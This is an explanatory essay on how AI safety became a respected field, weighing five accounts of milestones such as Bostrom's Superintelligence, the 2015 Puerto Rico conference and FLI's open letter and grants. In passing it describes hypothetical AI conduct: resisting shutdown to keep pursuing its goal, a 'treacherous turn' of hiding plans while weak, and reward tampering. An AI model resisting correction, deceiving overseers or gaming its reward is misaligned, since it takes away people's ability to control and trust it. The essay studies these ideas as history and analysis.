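# How AI safety became respectable: the standard story and its milestone events

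## What is the standard story, and who tells it?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Much of the field's attention goes to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In mid-2014, by one insider's count, fewer than five people worked full-time on the field's central technical problem. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People in the field often tell a standard story about the years between, in which AI safety rose steadily from a fringe worry to an accepted concern, and they tend to mark the rise with the same few events.

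### The concern and the organisations behind it

The central technical problem is alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A failure of alignment in a weak system is mostly a nuisance. The fear concerns superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Such a system would usually be better able to achieve its goal, whatever it was, if it kept running and controlled more resources. It would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it felt no hatred toward them.

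Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, use an off switch to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the designers assign a value to the switch being pressed. If that value is too low compared with the system's other options, the system has a reason to resist. If it is too high, the system has a reason to behave badly enough that its overseers press the switch. Making the system exactly indifferent also fails, because the system can then take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

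AI ethics is a neighbouring field that focuses on documented harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Relations between the two fields have often been poor.

Four organisations recur in the history. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They originally aimed to build a friendly, self-improving AI, and the focus on danger came later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, from 2005 until it closed in 2024. In 2014 Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three co-founders set up the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which makes grants, runs conferences and publishes open letters. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit,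 became widely known in 2023. Much of the field's money and many of its recruits have come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good.

### The story in five events

The standard story has five milestones:

- In July 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how such an intellect might arise and why people would struggle to control it.
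- In January 2015 FLI gathered AI professors, company researchers and risk organisations in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk followed with $10 million for research.
- In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors posted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which put the subject in terms that machine-learning researchers could work on.
- In January 2017 participants in a second FLI conference, at Asilomar in California, drew up 23 principles for AI research.
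- In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it.

In the standard story, a philosopher makes the argument, senior academics agree to discuss it, working researchers turn it into papers, and eventually the people who build the systems sign their names. None of five accounts written by participants and close observers between 2015 and 2026 includes all five events, and some of their authors would object to parts of the story.

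### Five tellings

The earliest and most excited account is MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, a July 2015 post on the institute's blog in which Nate Soares looked back over the previous twelve months. Bostrom's book had just come out when that period began. By the end of it, Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were all citing the book, and Gates had said that he didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. Soares placed the "turning point" at the January conference in Puerto Rico. He had arrived expecting to argue about whether superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, but people quickly agreed that they had work to do. He predicted that some would one day regard the conference as the birthplace of the alignment field.

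Soares was writing only six months after the event, which is early to declare a turning point, and MIRI's summer fundraiser opened the next day. MIRI had also just received $300,000 from the grants that Musk's donation paid for. The phrase suited a post meant to persuade donors that their past gifts had paid off and that new ones would matter even more. None of this makes the claim wrong. Soares attended the event, which gives his claim some weight, and he prefaced it with "as far as I can tell". But he also thanked MIRI's long-time backers and traced a good part of the momentum to earlier summits and blogs, which is a little hard to reconcile with a turning point in January.

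The phrase then appeared in the field's reference material. *Timeline of AI safety*, a long wiki chronology that Issa Rice started and Vipul Naik expanded, runs from the Golem of Chełm to 2025. In their entry for Puerto Rico, Rice and Naik attribute "turning point" to Soares and explain it as the moment when top academics began to focus on AI risk. Soares's own claim was broader and also covered technology executives and mainstream discussion. Rice and Naik label the period from 2013 to 2022 "Mainstreaming of AI safety", and in their yearly highlights for both 2015 and 2016 they write that the subject "continues to get more mainstream". They call "Concrete Problems" a landmark.

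Of the five tellings, Rice and Naik's comes closest to the standard story, with four of the five milestones. It omits the extinction statement. Its only entry for 30 May 2023, the day CAIS released the statement, records the launch of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. FLI's open letter from that March, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, has a long entry with signatories and press coverage. A gap in a wiki may not mean much, but a reader who learned the history there would think of 2023 as the year of the pause letter. The later entries don't show steady progress, either. They report that safety advocates saw the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as a major step backward.

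Burden and colleagues also describe a rise, but they include hardly any of the same events, leaving out Puerto Rico, "Concrete Problems" and Asilomar. They divide the history into three eras. The first is speculation, from Alan Turing in 1950 to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. The second begins around 2000, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom started to reason about AI systems as agents that maximise expected value, and ends with *Superintelligence*. In the third, the field gains money and researchers, and its work becomes more experimental. Bostrom's book marks the turning point, but they also credit deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that took off in 2012. They first suggest only that publicity around the book "may have contributed" to the growth that followed, but in their conclusion they attribute the recent burst of progress "in no small part" to the book and deep learning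 together.

Burden and colleagues describe a field that became more rigorous. They are pleased, for instance, that Paul Christiano questioned whether AI progress would come in a sudden jump, and that Ben Garfinkel questioned whether designers would actually build systems with dangerous sub-goals. This rigour is a fair sign of a maturing discipline but weaker evidence of acceptance, since a small group can become more rigorous while everyone else ignores it. Burden and colleagues put the number of people working on the problem in the hundreds.

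The journalist Kelsey Piper rejects half of the standard story. In "A Field Guide to AI Safety", published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, she calls it a mistake to describe the risk of human extinction as a fringe concern now reaching the mainstream. Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. His colleague I. J. Good agreed, and much later so did Stephen Hawking. In Piper's view, it was the field of people trying to solve the problem that was fringe until very recently. The only milestone she mentions is the extinction statement, and she uses it to ask why people would build something they think might kill everyone, rather than to mark a success.

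Piper's distinction is useful, but the worry's distinguished history proves less than she wants it to, because a few famous people can hold a view that their colleagues find eccentric. In *Our Final Century*, a book about threats to civilisation, Martin Rees placed Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", at the edge of the visionary fringe or beyond it. Kurzweil was an optimist, but Vinge had warned of human extinction. So at least one sympathetic scientist still considered the worry fringe in the early 2000s.

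David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, gives the most personal version of the standard story in *Diary of a "Doomer"*, a series of posts from 2026. When he started a master's degree in Montreal in 2013, he was already worried about AI, and his labmates thought he was crazy. After *Superintelligence* appeared, Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors and a founder of deep learning, sent the lab a radio interview in which he played down the danger, along with an article criticising FLI's first open letter. Krueger objected, and in a thread that ran to 66 replies he told his colleagues that the study of these risks was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field. Eight years later Bengio signed the extinction statement, which Krueger says he initiated.

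Krueger's account is less neat. He describes his years of arguing as slow and steady progress, and says concern about extinction finally feels as if it is going mainstream, but he immediately adds that it has felt that way before. The first time was around 2016, when "Concrete Problems" and a safety workshop at a major machine-learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy. He was disappointed then, and he says the pattern repeated. He also has a different candidate for the turning point. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, was speaking publicly about the risk by 2013, and Krueger thinks that should have settled whether serious experts were worried. It didn't, because the deep-learning researchers around Krueger saw Russell as old school.

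| Telling | *Superintelligence* | Puerto Rico | "Concrete Problems" | Asilomar | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares for MIRI, 2015 | yes | yes | too early | too early | too early |
| *Timeline of AI safety*, entries to 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Burden and colleagues, 2023 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Piper in Asterisk, 2023 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Krueger, parts 1 and 2, 2026 | yes | open letter only | yes | no | yes |

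Four of the five tellings include *Superintelligence*, but only Rice and Naik mention Asilomar. Some of the gaps have simple explanations. Burden and colleagues, for example, discuss GPT-3 but not ChatGPT, so they had probably finished writing before CAIS published anything. Even so, the five-event sequence is a composite, not any one author's account. The tellings agree more about the field's growing respectability than about the events along the way. They also disagree about its causes. Soares credits a book, a conference and years of advocacy. Piper and Krueger give much of the credit to improvements in AI, which would mean the field could have become respectable without some of its milestones.

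The narrators are not neutral either. Soares's institute was raising money, Krueger contributed to one of the milestones, and Burden and colleagues close their chapter by calling for more research in their own field. This is normal for the history of a young movement, since the people who know what happened are mostly those who were involved, but it is a reason to check their claims against other evidence.

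### Three levels of respectability

The disagreement arises partly because these authors use "mainstream" to mean several things. A subject is respectable when people treat it as legitimate, and for AI risk that can happen at three levels.

The lowest level of respectability is permission to study the risk. A researcher can write a paper on it, get a grant for it and present it at a good conference without damaging their career, even if colleagues doubt that the danger is real. Belief is a higher level, at which people outside the original circle think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that the chance is large enough to matter. Action means that companies, governments or individuals change what they do because of the risk, and give something up to do so. For example, a firm might delay a product, or a legislature might pass a law that binds AI developers.

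People can accept that others work on AI risk without believing in the risk themselves. Krueger recalls telling strangers at conferences after 2016 that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They said that was cool and told him about their own research. Open hostility had become rarer, though it never quite stopped, and hardly anybody seemed worried. By Krueger's account, Bengio had by then moved from calling the concern nonsense to thinking it valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems.

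Nine years after Bostrom's book, the Center for AI Safety still thought people could find it hard to speak openly about AI's most severe risks. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) hailed "a historic coalition of AI experts", but the preamble to the statement, as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that voicing such concerns can be difficult and that the statement was meant to help.

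People can also come to believe in the danger without acting as an outsider would expect. Piper asks why executives signed the statement and then went on building AI. Her answer is that they disagree profoundly with the pessimists about what the danger is and what would reduce it, so continuing can seem reasonable to them. Whether or not that excuses anyone, a signature is evidence of what someone is willing to say they believe, and we can infer little from it about what they will give up.

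Funding is harder to classify. Musk acted when he gave $10 million, and Soares reports the donation as a sign that the field was turning. But the money went to research, and a researcher could accept a grant without believing in the danger or changing how AI gets built. For the field as a whole, a research grant counts mainly as permission to study the danger.

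## Why does the story begin with a book in 2014?

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, people had been trying for at least fifteen years to get AI researchers to discuss what would happen if their field succeeded. Stuart Russell ran a workshop on the question, "The Big Picture", in the late 1990s. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell's interview notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he came away with the impression that most of his field had no interest in the long-term impact of major advances. Several other attempts followed before Bostrom's book, and most went badly or had little effect.

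### Attempts before the book

MIRI, then still called the Singularity Institute, tried to gain prestige by associating with well-known people. In 2006 it founded the Singularity Summit with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The yearly conference featured about 25 eminent speakers over two days, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's history, calls the Summit the institute's main publicity device. By attending, well-known guests tacitly endorsed the institute's seriousness, though not necessarily its views. But they talked about whatever technology interested them, and one supporter found it bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the institute. In December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a school Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit and the "Singularity" brand. The institute put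 the money towards hiring mathematicians and renamed itself MIRI. The new name dropped both "singularity" and "artificial intelligence", a term that parts of the software industry still found embarrassing.

Meanwhile the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had seriously considered the subject. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, all established researchers. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

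*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" among the panellists about an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea that machines might design ever better machines in a runaway process. The panellists also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and the group that studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. For anyone hoping to win the field over, this was worse than being ignored, because leading researchers had considered the worry and recommended reassurance. Still, some panellists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the panel thought that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that long-running study of AI's effects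 back to the panel.

Three years later the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, announced a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Hui (2012) quotes Price calling AI risk "a flakey concern" in most people's eyes and saying that he hoped to advance it "in the respectable scientific community". In the University of Cambridge announcement, Price added that if the risks were real, keeping them outside serious study for sociological reasons would be dangerous. That is a good argument for allowing people to study a risk, because it doesn't require anyone to believe in the risk first.

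The press covered Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with pictures of red-eyed robots. Practical Ethics' *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* collects the headlines, one of which announced a "Terminator centre". The founders had also announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a progress report from 2013.

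Russell had more luck in August 2013, when he chaired a panel at IJCAI, a major AI conference, in Beijing. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he told the audience that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalls that the panellists wondered whether anyone would come on a Friday afternoon, but the hall was full, more so than for many plenary sessions. The panellists disagreed, though. She remembers arguing over whether humanity ever faces existential threats, and Sebastian Thrun, who had also sat on the 2009 panel, was extremely optimistic.

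Russell's line reappeared the following spring in a newspaper article that he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The version in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking and colleagues, 2014), was tied to the release of a new Johnny Depp film. The four wrote that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly reply that we'd leave the lights on, yet this was roughly how people were treating AI. They complained that little serious research was happening outside four institutes: CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. The complaint was partly advertising, since CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* identifies three of the four as its own advisers, and Tegmark was a founder of FLI. Still, Hawking, the Nobel laureate Wilczek, and Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had put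 the worry before the general public a few months before Bostrom's book came out.

### The argument, step by step

Bostrom's thesis is more cautious than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an academic reconstruction of the central argument, summarizes the thesis as the claim that an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that, if one happens, existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

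Bostrom begins by claiming that machines can greatly exceed us. People can copy a digital mind, edit it, and give it more memory or faster hardware, none of which is easy with a brain. He thinks the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

Then comes speed. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, sets out Bostrom's formula:

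rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. At first human developers supply most of the effort, but beyond a "crossover point" the system does most of the work itself. If its effort then rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, its intelligence grows only linearly. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely enough to plan for, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

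A fast takeoff matters because the leading project's head start could give the first superintelligence a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it shape the future without effective opposition. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog's chapter-by-chapter commentary, calls this the first mover thesis.

How it would use that power depends on its goals, about which Bostrom makes two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage's example is an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass. The thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily be wise and kind, but not that a dangerous goal is likely. The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's name for the familiar point that most goals, even counting grass, give a system reason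 to keep running and gather resources. He adds that they also give it reason to keep its goals unchanged and improve its own thinking. Designers would therefore have to specify a goal that stays safe when a very capable agent pursues it literally, and most of the simple goals Bostrom examines fail this test.

Engineers usually deal with such problems by testing, but the last step of the argument explains why testing might not help. An AI whose goal is to please its sponsor might work out that the surest method is to turn him into a grinning idiot. If it is still weak, it has a reason to hide the plan and behave well until nobody can stop it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls the switch from behaving well to carrying out the plan a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour during testing is then poor evidence of good behaviour later, and if the takeoff is fast, people may not get a second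 try.

The early objections that Brundage collects nearly all concern the takeoff, which is the least certain step in the case for extreme danger and one that the case depends on heavily. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" means having many good mental modules, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that more effort reliably produces faster technological progress. Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which in Bostrom's terms means recalcitrance could rise steeply. If any of them is right, orthogonality and instrumental convergence could still be true, but people would have time to watch weaker systems fail and correct them.

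### Old parts and new parts

Much of this was already in print. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Steve Omohundro had argued in a 2008 conference paper that advanced AI systems would share certain basic drives. Bostrom himself had set out both theses about goals in a 2012 journal article.

Bostrom's book draws heavily on MIRI's writers. Its comparison between the village idiot and Einstein comes from Yudkowsky. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) traces the framing of the whole debate, in which a superintelligence is friendly or hostile depending on its programmed goals, to a text Yudkowsky wrote for the institute in 2001. Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, thinks this framing did some harm because it made the danger look like a technical problem and left the economic system that produces AI unexamined. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term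 Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had made the case briefly before the book appeared. Bostrom's *CV* also lists a 2013 article, "Why we need Friendly AI", written with Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI.

None of this was secret, and influence ran both ways, because Bostrom had been thinking about superintelligence since the 1990s. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile by Khatchadourian (2015), describes how Bostrom joined an online discussion group of Extropians, technological utopians who hoped to abolish death. Khatchadourian judges that the book was never meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom's contribution was to apply the standards of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought.

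Before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, readers had to piece together the case for AI risk from conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Brundage found the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of them. Bostrom joined the steps into one argument, gave several of them names that remained in use, and showed how each of the obvious remedies, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, might fail. Yudkowsky, in *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, describes it as the original book-length introduction to alignment theory.

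### Who was persuaded?

The book became a New York Times best-seller within months, even though Khatchadourian calls it "a dense meditation". In early August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he called AI probably our biggest existential threat. Bill Gates sided with Musk in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 28 January 2015 and later recommended the book. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, who like Musk and Gates were not AI researchers, regarded it as important.

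Academic reviewers took longer. Brundage, then at Arizona State University, submitted his review to the journal Futures in September 2014, and it appeared online in August 2015. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the risks of future AI, but found the chapters on what society should do abstract and short on concrete proposals. He was a sympathetic reader who later joined Bostrom's institute. Goertzel's paper *Superintelligence* (2015) reviewed Bostrom alongside Yudkowsky, but in a journal with transhumanist roots, which was hardly mainstream either.

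AI researchers were mostly unmoved by the book. Khatchadourian observed that those who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier of Microsoft refused to call it a debate because he thought people were turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition. Etzioni and Andrew Ng, another prominent sceptic of the following years, had both sat on the AAAI panel in 2009, so some of the sceptics had already rejected the idea before the book appeared.

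GiveWell was investigating the risk as a possible cause for donors, and its staff looked for good counterarguments. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (GiveWell, 2015) calls the book the most detailed argument for this kind of danger, without endorsing all of it. The staff asked senior computer scientists and read an online discussion of the book at Edge.org, but found most of the replies unconvincing. Many critics attacked the idea of a conscious machine with hostile emotions, while Bostrom worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. But GiveWell also reported that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before FLI's open letter of January 2015, which appeared six months after the book.

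### The book as an artifact

If *Superintelligence* persuaded few AI researchers and much of its content was old, there must be another reason to begin the story with it. The blogger Scott Alexander offers one in *Book Review*, an essay on Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He writes that, apart from its contents, Russell's book matters as an artifact, a "crystallized proof" that top scientists think AI safety deserves a book. *Superintelligence* used to fill this role. It could influence people who never read it, as long as they knew that an Oxford professor wrote it, a university press published it and Bill Gates liked it.

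The Summits had also relied on borrowed standing, but writing a book commits someone to a whole argument in a way that a half-hour talk about robotics doesn't. Alexander thinks *Superintelligence* lent that standing imperfectly. A philosopher wrote it, and it was "unabashedly a weird book", full of scenarios such as an AI that freezes everyone so that it hasn't technically killed them. Russell's book kept the strange ideas but dwelt on them less, and Alexander could imagine his own mother nodding along to it. He isn't a detached judge, since his blog has an entry in Russell's index, but his point about how such books work seems right. They show that someone with standing holds a view and that a serious publisher will print it, which helps other people get permission to study the subject. They are weak evidence that the writer's peers agree.

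Starting the history with Bostrom's 2014 book leaves out the earlier mailing lists, the headlines about robots and the AAAI panel that rejected the warnings about AI. It also makes it easy to credit the book with a change that was already under way. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk about five years after the panel, its co-chair, Selman, recalled that members had found the warnings too alarmist, and he reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work, after more than fifty years, and progress seemed to be speeding up. He did not mention Bostrom's book. Selman was explaining why colleagues now thought human-level AI was approaching, not whether they thought it dangerous, and he saw no consensus on what to do. But researchers who expect a technology to arrive have more reason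 to ask whether it is safe. If Bostrom had published in 2009, researchers might have found his warnings too alarmist, as the panel did.

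## What did the 2015 Puerto Rico conference settle?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded the year before, held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Six months after *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom and Yudkowsky met there with the kind of senior AI researcher whom the book had mostly left unmoved. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to find research directions that would help people get the most out of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, later wrote in *Life 3.0*, as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, that he wanted to shift the conversation "from worrying to working", so that people would stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start right away.

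This was shrewd, but a meeting designed to get past the question of how worried to be was unlikely to answer it.

### Who came, and what they left unrecorded

The scientific organising committee had eleven members, including Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, the three founders of Google's AI company DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. No member was from MIRI or FHI. AI professors who would have ignored an invitation from Yudkowsky could accept one from this committee without embarrassment.

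Jaan Tallinn paid for the whole conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), which puts attendance at 79. The caption to the group photograph also lists 79 people, so it is probably a full list. At least 19 of them belonged to FLI, MIRI, FHI or CSER, so about a quarter of the attendees were already convinced that AI safety mattered. The rest included economists, lawyers, Google's general counsel, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher then at Google. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, are not in the photograph.

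The programme had five three-hour sessions, with long breaks for discussion groups on the beach. After an overview, participants spent one session each on the economy, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, and on law and ethics. The remaining session, on Sunday afternoon, was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and the panel included Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and DeepMind's Shane Legg. The organisers had asked that morning's speakers to leave machine goals and ethics for this session. The conference therefore took superintelligence seriously, but treated it as an open question and as one topic among several.

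Outsiders know little about what anyone said. FLI kept journalists out and invoked the Chatham House rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't identify the speaker. Under FLI's stricter version, nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. Most speakers released their slides, but Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did not, and FLI published no record of the panel discussions. We can't tell whether Selman disagreed with Bostrom at the conference, or whether anybody changed their mind.

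Soares, who called the conference a turning point, wrote in his post for MIRI of a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Conn (2015), writing for FLI, recalled that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed" an open letter. Both were close to the event and wrote for organisations that benefited from it. The consensus Soares described is modest, since a person can agree that many challenges lie ahead without expecting anyone to build a superintelligence.

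### What a signatory accepted

FLI published the letter on 11 January. By then more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and by the end of the year the letter had over 8,600 signatures.

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild and only a few paragraphs long. It does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction". The "broad consensus" it describes is only that AI research is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more. The signatories call the potential benefits huge and can imagine an end to disease and poverty. They also mention "potential pitfalls", but never specify them. They recommend more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and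 explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

People who signed the letter agreed that AI was advancing, that research on making it dependable and useful was important and timely, and that this research could begin at once. They did not have to believe that superintelligence was possible, let alone likely or dangerous, and they did not commit to doing anything. The letter even cites the sceptical AAAI panel as a precedent.

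This left room for people with differing views to sign. The signatories included Oren Etzioni, who had complained of a "Frankenstein complex", Bengio, despite the doubts that Krueger remembers from this period, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A sceptic could accept everything the letter called for, so it would be unfair to call any of them inconsistent.

In July 2015, a second FLI letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including LeCun and Etzioni. AI researchers were evidently willing to demand action on a danger they believed in, but FLI had not asked them to demand any in January.

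Press coverage of the January letter was more alarming than the letter itself. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". When Musk donated his $10 million a few days later, The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Readers who knew the letter only from the press could easily have thought that thousands of scientists had endorsed Bostrom's views.

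### From a vacuum cleaner to superintelligence

The letter came with a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which deals with superintelligence directly. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted this list of possible projects with comments from Horvitz, Hassabis, MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser and many others. Roughly the first half covers near-term matters such as unemployment, privacy and liability for self-driving car crashes.

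They sort the technical work under four headings:

- Verification asks whether the engineers built the system right, meaning that it provably has the properties they specified.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system, since one that meets its specification can still behave badly.
- Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

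The most important distinction is between verification and validity. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what people wanted. For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. The designers should have specified a clean floor. A proof can't reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

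The second half applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. A very capable system might manipulate its own reward signal, as the vacuum cleaner does on a small scale. It might also resist being switched off. Russell and his co-authors cite Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals for this, but introduce it with "It has been argued that". They call for research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people shut them down or change their goals. An AI researcher who found *Superintelligence* absurd could recognise the vacuum cleaner's fault as an ordinary engineering problem and then read about the same fault in a stronger machine. The document also cites papers by MIRI, which had written several overviews of its research for the conference.

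To justify long-term work, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compare it to home insurance. People insure a house even though it probably won't burn down, and a modest investment in research likewise needs only a "non-negligible" probability. By this they mean the probability that researchers will succeed in building very capable AI, not that such AI will cause a catastrophe. They also warn against confident dismissals, noting that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933. The argument is a sound case for modest investment, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to slow down or redirect a whole field. For that, people would need to think the danger fairly large.

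The intelligence explosion comes last. The three drafters call it a possible subject for research and quote the AAAI panel's finding of "overall skepticism" about it. This was candid, and it also meant that sceptics could find their own opinion in the document they were endorsing. Even so, some critics called the agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) reported and "vigorously" rejected in a later version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

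### Where the money went

According to Conn, Musk announced his gift at the end of the conference. The public learned of it on 15 January from a statement reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Musk explained that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed with them. This slightly overstated what the signatories had said in the letter.

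Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million in total, and on 1 July FLI named 37 winners. Musk had capped his share of this first round at $6 million, spread evenly over three years. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project linked to GiveWell, which added $1,186,000, as Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains. FLI has given totals between $6.5 million and $7.1 million for the round. The individual awards listed in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, and the percentages below use that sum. Some of the more notable awards were:

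| Lead researcher | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Safety constraints and ethics in group decisions | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Predicting and detecting AI failures | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
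| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Explanations for complex AI systems | $200,000 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Human oversight of AI decisions | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | Forecasting AI's impacts | $49,310 |

Bostrom's joint Oxford-Cambridge centre received 22 per cent of the money. MIRI's two grants, which totalled the $300,000 that Soares reported, made up less than 5 per cent. Most of the other grants went to university researchers for work such as checking software, detecting anomalies or studying the job market. Only two of the 37 project titles mention superintelligence.

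Thirteen of the 37 lead researchers appear in the group photograph from San Juan, and together they received about half of the money, largely because of Bostrom's grant. Three of them (Russell, Rossi and Selman) had helped organise the conference. Some overlap was unavoidable in such a small field, and Open Philanthropy judged that the review panel had chosen on quality. But its own staff also had ties to applicants. It disclosed that Soares, by then the head of MIRI, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The 24 winners who had not been in San Juan, including Veloso, a past president of AAAI, are better evidence that the subject was spreading.

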